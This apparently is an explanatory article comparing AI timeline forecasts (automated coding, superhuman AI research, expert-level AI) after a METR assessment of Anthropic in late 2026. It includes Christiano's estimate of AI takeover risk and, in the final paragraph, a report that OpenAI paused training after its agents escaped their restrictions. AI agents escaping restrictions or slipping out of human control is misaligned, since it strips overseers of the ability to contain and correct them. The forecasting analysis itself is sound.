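Several forecasters brought their dates forward within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came out on 5 November 2026. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now thinks AI able to do all AI research will probably arrive in 2027. A panel of experts surveyed in spring 2026 had expected general human-level AI around 2050.

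Much of the gap between forecasts exists because forecasters are predicting different events. An AI might write all of a company's code but still choose poor experiments, or do all of the company's research but still be a poor lawyer. A forecaster can therefore expect fully automated coding in 2028 and general human-level AI in 2040 without contradiction.

### AI that does all the coding

The AI Futures Project calls an AI an automated coder if the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group's model originally predicted when such an AI would arrive by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizon. This requires guessing what time horizon an automated coder would have and whether each doubling will take less time than the last. A critique on the Longterm Wiki points out that changing the second guess alone could move the date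 from 2028 to 2049.

The group accepts the criticism. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, and each forecaster chose how to weight the methods. One uses the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extend that relation to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an automated coder. They admit that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

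They put the most weight on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

months until an automated coder = T × log₂[(final uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1)],

where T is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

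| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 7 months | February 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

Each extra month of doubling time delays the automated coder by more than four months. The last two rows use the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring and the uplift that METR measured among new participants in its late-2025 trial. Kokotajlo treats METR's measurement as roughly a lower bound.

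Anthropic's surveys are the main evidence for the doubling time. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, 4, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubles about every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthens this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who think uplift is growing more slowly. The two-month estimate is very sensitive to error in the first survey, because an uplift of 1.25 is only 0.25 above 1. If the first uplift was really 1.5, the doubling time would be 2.7 months, and if it was 1.1, 1.4 months.

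Kokotajlo was struck that he got roughly the same date from time horizon, uplift and revenue, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he guessed the parameters for all three. Brendan Halstead's version of the full model gave about a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for what the model leaves out.

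### AI that does all the research

The group's next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This takes more than coding ability, because the pace of research in the model depends on how many experiments a company can run and on its research taste, the skill of choosing informative experiments and learning from them. Lifland and his co-forecasters estimate that a top human researcher gets about four times as much from the same experiments as a typical one at an AI company. Coding and experimental compute are weak complements in the model, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so faster coding has diminishing returns when the supply of chips is fixed.

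METR's finding surprised the group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Before the report, he put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down.

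| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

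Most of the five methods depend on data from Anthropic, so they don't count as five separate confirmations. The forecast dates also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Anthropic put the share of research that Claude leads at 1% in February and 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% around February 2028, while an S-curve passes 90% a year earlier.

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Lifland and colleagues got it by running their model with many different assumptions and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Such runs were rare, so the ones they kept were unusually fast. If AI is actually speeding up progress only 1.2-fold, as METR's low figure for the overall pace implies, they kept the wrong runs. The dates also move later if the runs must match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues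 published quickly, warned of possible errors, and reached no firm conclusion about why the August model had been wrong.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though, barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His estimate is a judgement rather than a model's output, but it allows for the possibility that a single report has shifted everyone's views too far.

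Jack Clark's forecast came before METR's report. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026), he put the chance that an AI could build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. This milestone is close to a superhuman AI researcher but stricter in one respect, because a company might prefer its AI researchers to its human ones and still need people to approve training runs or repair data centres. Clark also writes in his newsletter that the world is in the early stages of the "singularity", which he defines as progress too fast for people to make sense of. That doesn't require any AI to build a successor.

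Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among more than 20 researchers who warned of an intelligence explosion in a paper published on 28 September by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. They wrote that some "tentative extrapolations" suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This would fall short of full automation, because people could still decide which projects to run.

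In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reports the pioneers' estimate that one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level. The pioneers think an explosion could compress years of progress into months, and in one scenario a year's progress into weeks. They aren't certain of this, and they name several obstacles: too little computing power, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns and long training runs. They ask governments to require more information about automated research and to prepare ways of pausing it. Pachocki and Clark can see evidence that outsiders can't, which gives the warning some weight, but its timing is still a tentative extrapolation.

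### AI that outperforms experts in every field

A superhuman AI researcher could still be worse than people at most other jobs. The AI Futures Project therefore has a separate milestone for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Other forecasters use similar but not identical definitions.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Models and judgement | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
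| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Judgement | About one in three within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Judgement informed by models | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Judgement | About 20% before 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April–May 2026 | Survey | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, has joined OpenAI's board, and formerly led safety work at the US government's AI institute. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he describes AI so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have little chance of controlling it. His one-in-three estimate assumes that developers do not slow down. He separately puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and considerably higher if developers go at full speed. He is more confident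 that progress will speed up. In his Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

Erdil, first author of *Estimating Idea Production*, debated Kokotajlo later that month. The figures in the table come from Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, and concern an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. These predictions differ so much that we should have good evidence within a year about who is closer.

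The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted both conversations, predicts a date between theirs. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes him as saying that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that general AI arrives before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that general AI exists. Someone who held both median views would therefore give only a 40% chance by 2050. The survey set a demanding standard for general AI, which had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also took place months before METR's report.

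Mertens and Thompson's forecast about ordinary office work can sound similar, but an AI could meet it without surpassing the best expert at anything. They project that by 2029 language models will complete most text-based tasks with average success rates of 80% to 95%, at a quality that is just good enough. They expect near-perfect success, or the same success rates at higher quality, to take several more years.

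### Forecasts that can already be checked

In August 2025 METR ran a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, in which experts gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. If Anthropic's index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as Epoch's roughly does, METR's twofold pace means that the growth rate of effective compute has doubled at one company and would have to rise by another half to triple. The superforecasters' 8% now looks too low, although the forecast is still open and progress across the industry shows no comparable doubling.

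According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimates imply a factor of 1.7 by October, but its low estimate implies about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range. His forecast would also be closer to METR's central estimates if he meant an average for the year, because AI contributed less in the spring than in the autumn.

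The AI Futures Project has the longest record, and its forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. METR's finding contradicts that lower estimate. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that by April, Kokotajlo had already moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

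In August, the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Three months later, it calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two claims are compatible because the August grade combined many predictions, while the November calculation covers only one. Still, a single new estimate moved Lifland's median by about three years, so further large revisions seem likely. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave early 2031 as a median for full automation of AI research, then withdrew part of the answer after more thought and said these views weren't very stable.

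Anthropic has predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research credits the company for making a prediction at all but argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true. METR's October evidence supports Redwood's view so far, since AI still contributed to Anthropic's research mostly by assisting its researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, which is a reason to put less weight on 2050. But Naam finds that *AI 2027*, like extensions of METR's trend, greatly overestimated how well AI would do on real research tasks. Someone who corrects for only one of these errors will be too confident in either fast or slow progress.

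### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The return to research affects what happens after AI takes over research more than it affects when that happens. Most of the methods in the group's November table extend a recent trend and don't model further speed-up from automation. By contrast, a toy model by Tom Davidson that Lifland and colleagues also use predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. If the return is too low for that, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could lead to a lot of rapid progress, but AI that beats experts at everything could still take a long time to arrive.

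OpenAI's spending projections implied that growth in compute would slow around 2028. Such a slowdown would hardly affect a forecast for 2027, but if AI hasn't automated research by 2029, it could delay automation by years. A forecaster can therefore reasonably give a high chance that AI automates research before 2029 and still think it quite possible that this won't happen until 2040.

Forecasters also disagree about how computing power limits research once AI does it. If research effort depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, as in one version of Whitfill and Wu's model, extra AI researchers would achieve far less than the AI Futures Project assumes. In August, the group made its assumptions somewhat more cautious by simulating the time needed to retrain a model before new algorithms can help, which reduced the chance of a very fast intelligence explosion. In a quarter of his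 simulations, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between an automated coder and AI that beats experts at everything, to allow for delays that the model might miss. But he also allowed for AI speeding up chip production, which would make a transition of more than five years unlikely.

The largest disagreement over near-term dates is whether gains on well-specified tasks carry over to research. Halstead was encouraged by early results from P-Zero Research, which suggested that Claude Opus 5 had matched experts' research taste on problems with checkable answers. If this skill carries over to open-ended projects, a 2027 date is plausible. The failures of Kirgis and colleagues' agents are a reason to doubt that it does. Halstead himself suspects that poor judgement and unreliable behaviour could become the bottleneck even if technical skill keeps improving, which would slow the growth in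 uplift that his forecast depends on.

Deliberate slowdowns would delay all of these events, but forecasters account for them differently. The AI Futures Project's dates and Christiano's one-in-three estimate both assume that nobody slows down much. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on that assumption, and a 30% chance of a pause long enough to rule it out. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. By late September, OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models after its agents escaped their restrictions, so the chance of a longer pause is not negligible. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. If companies or governments follow this advice, there might be no superhuman AI researcher in 2027 even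 if the forecasters were right about the technology.
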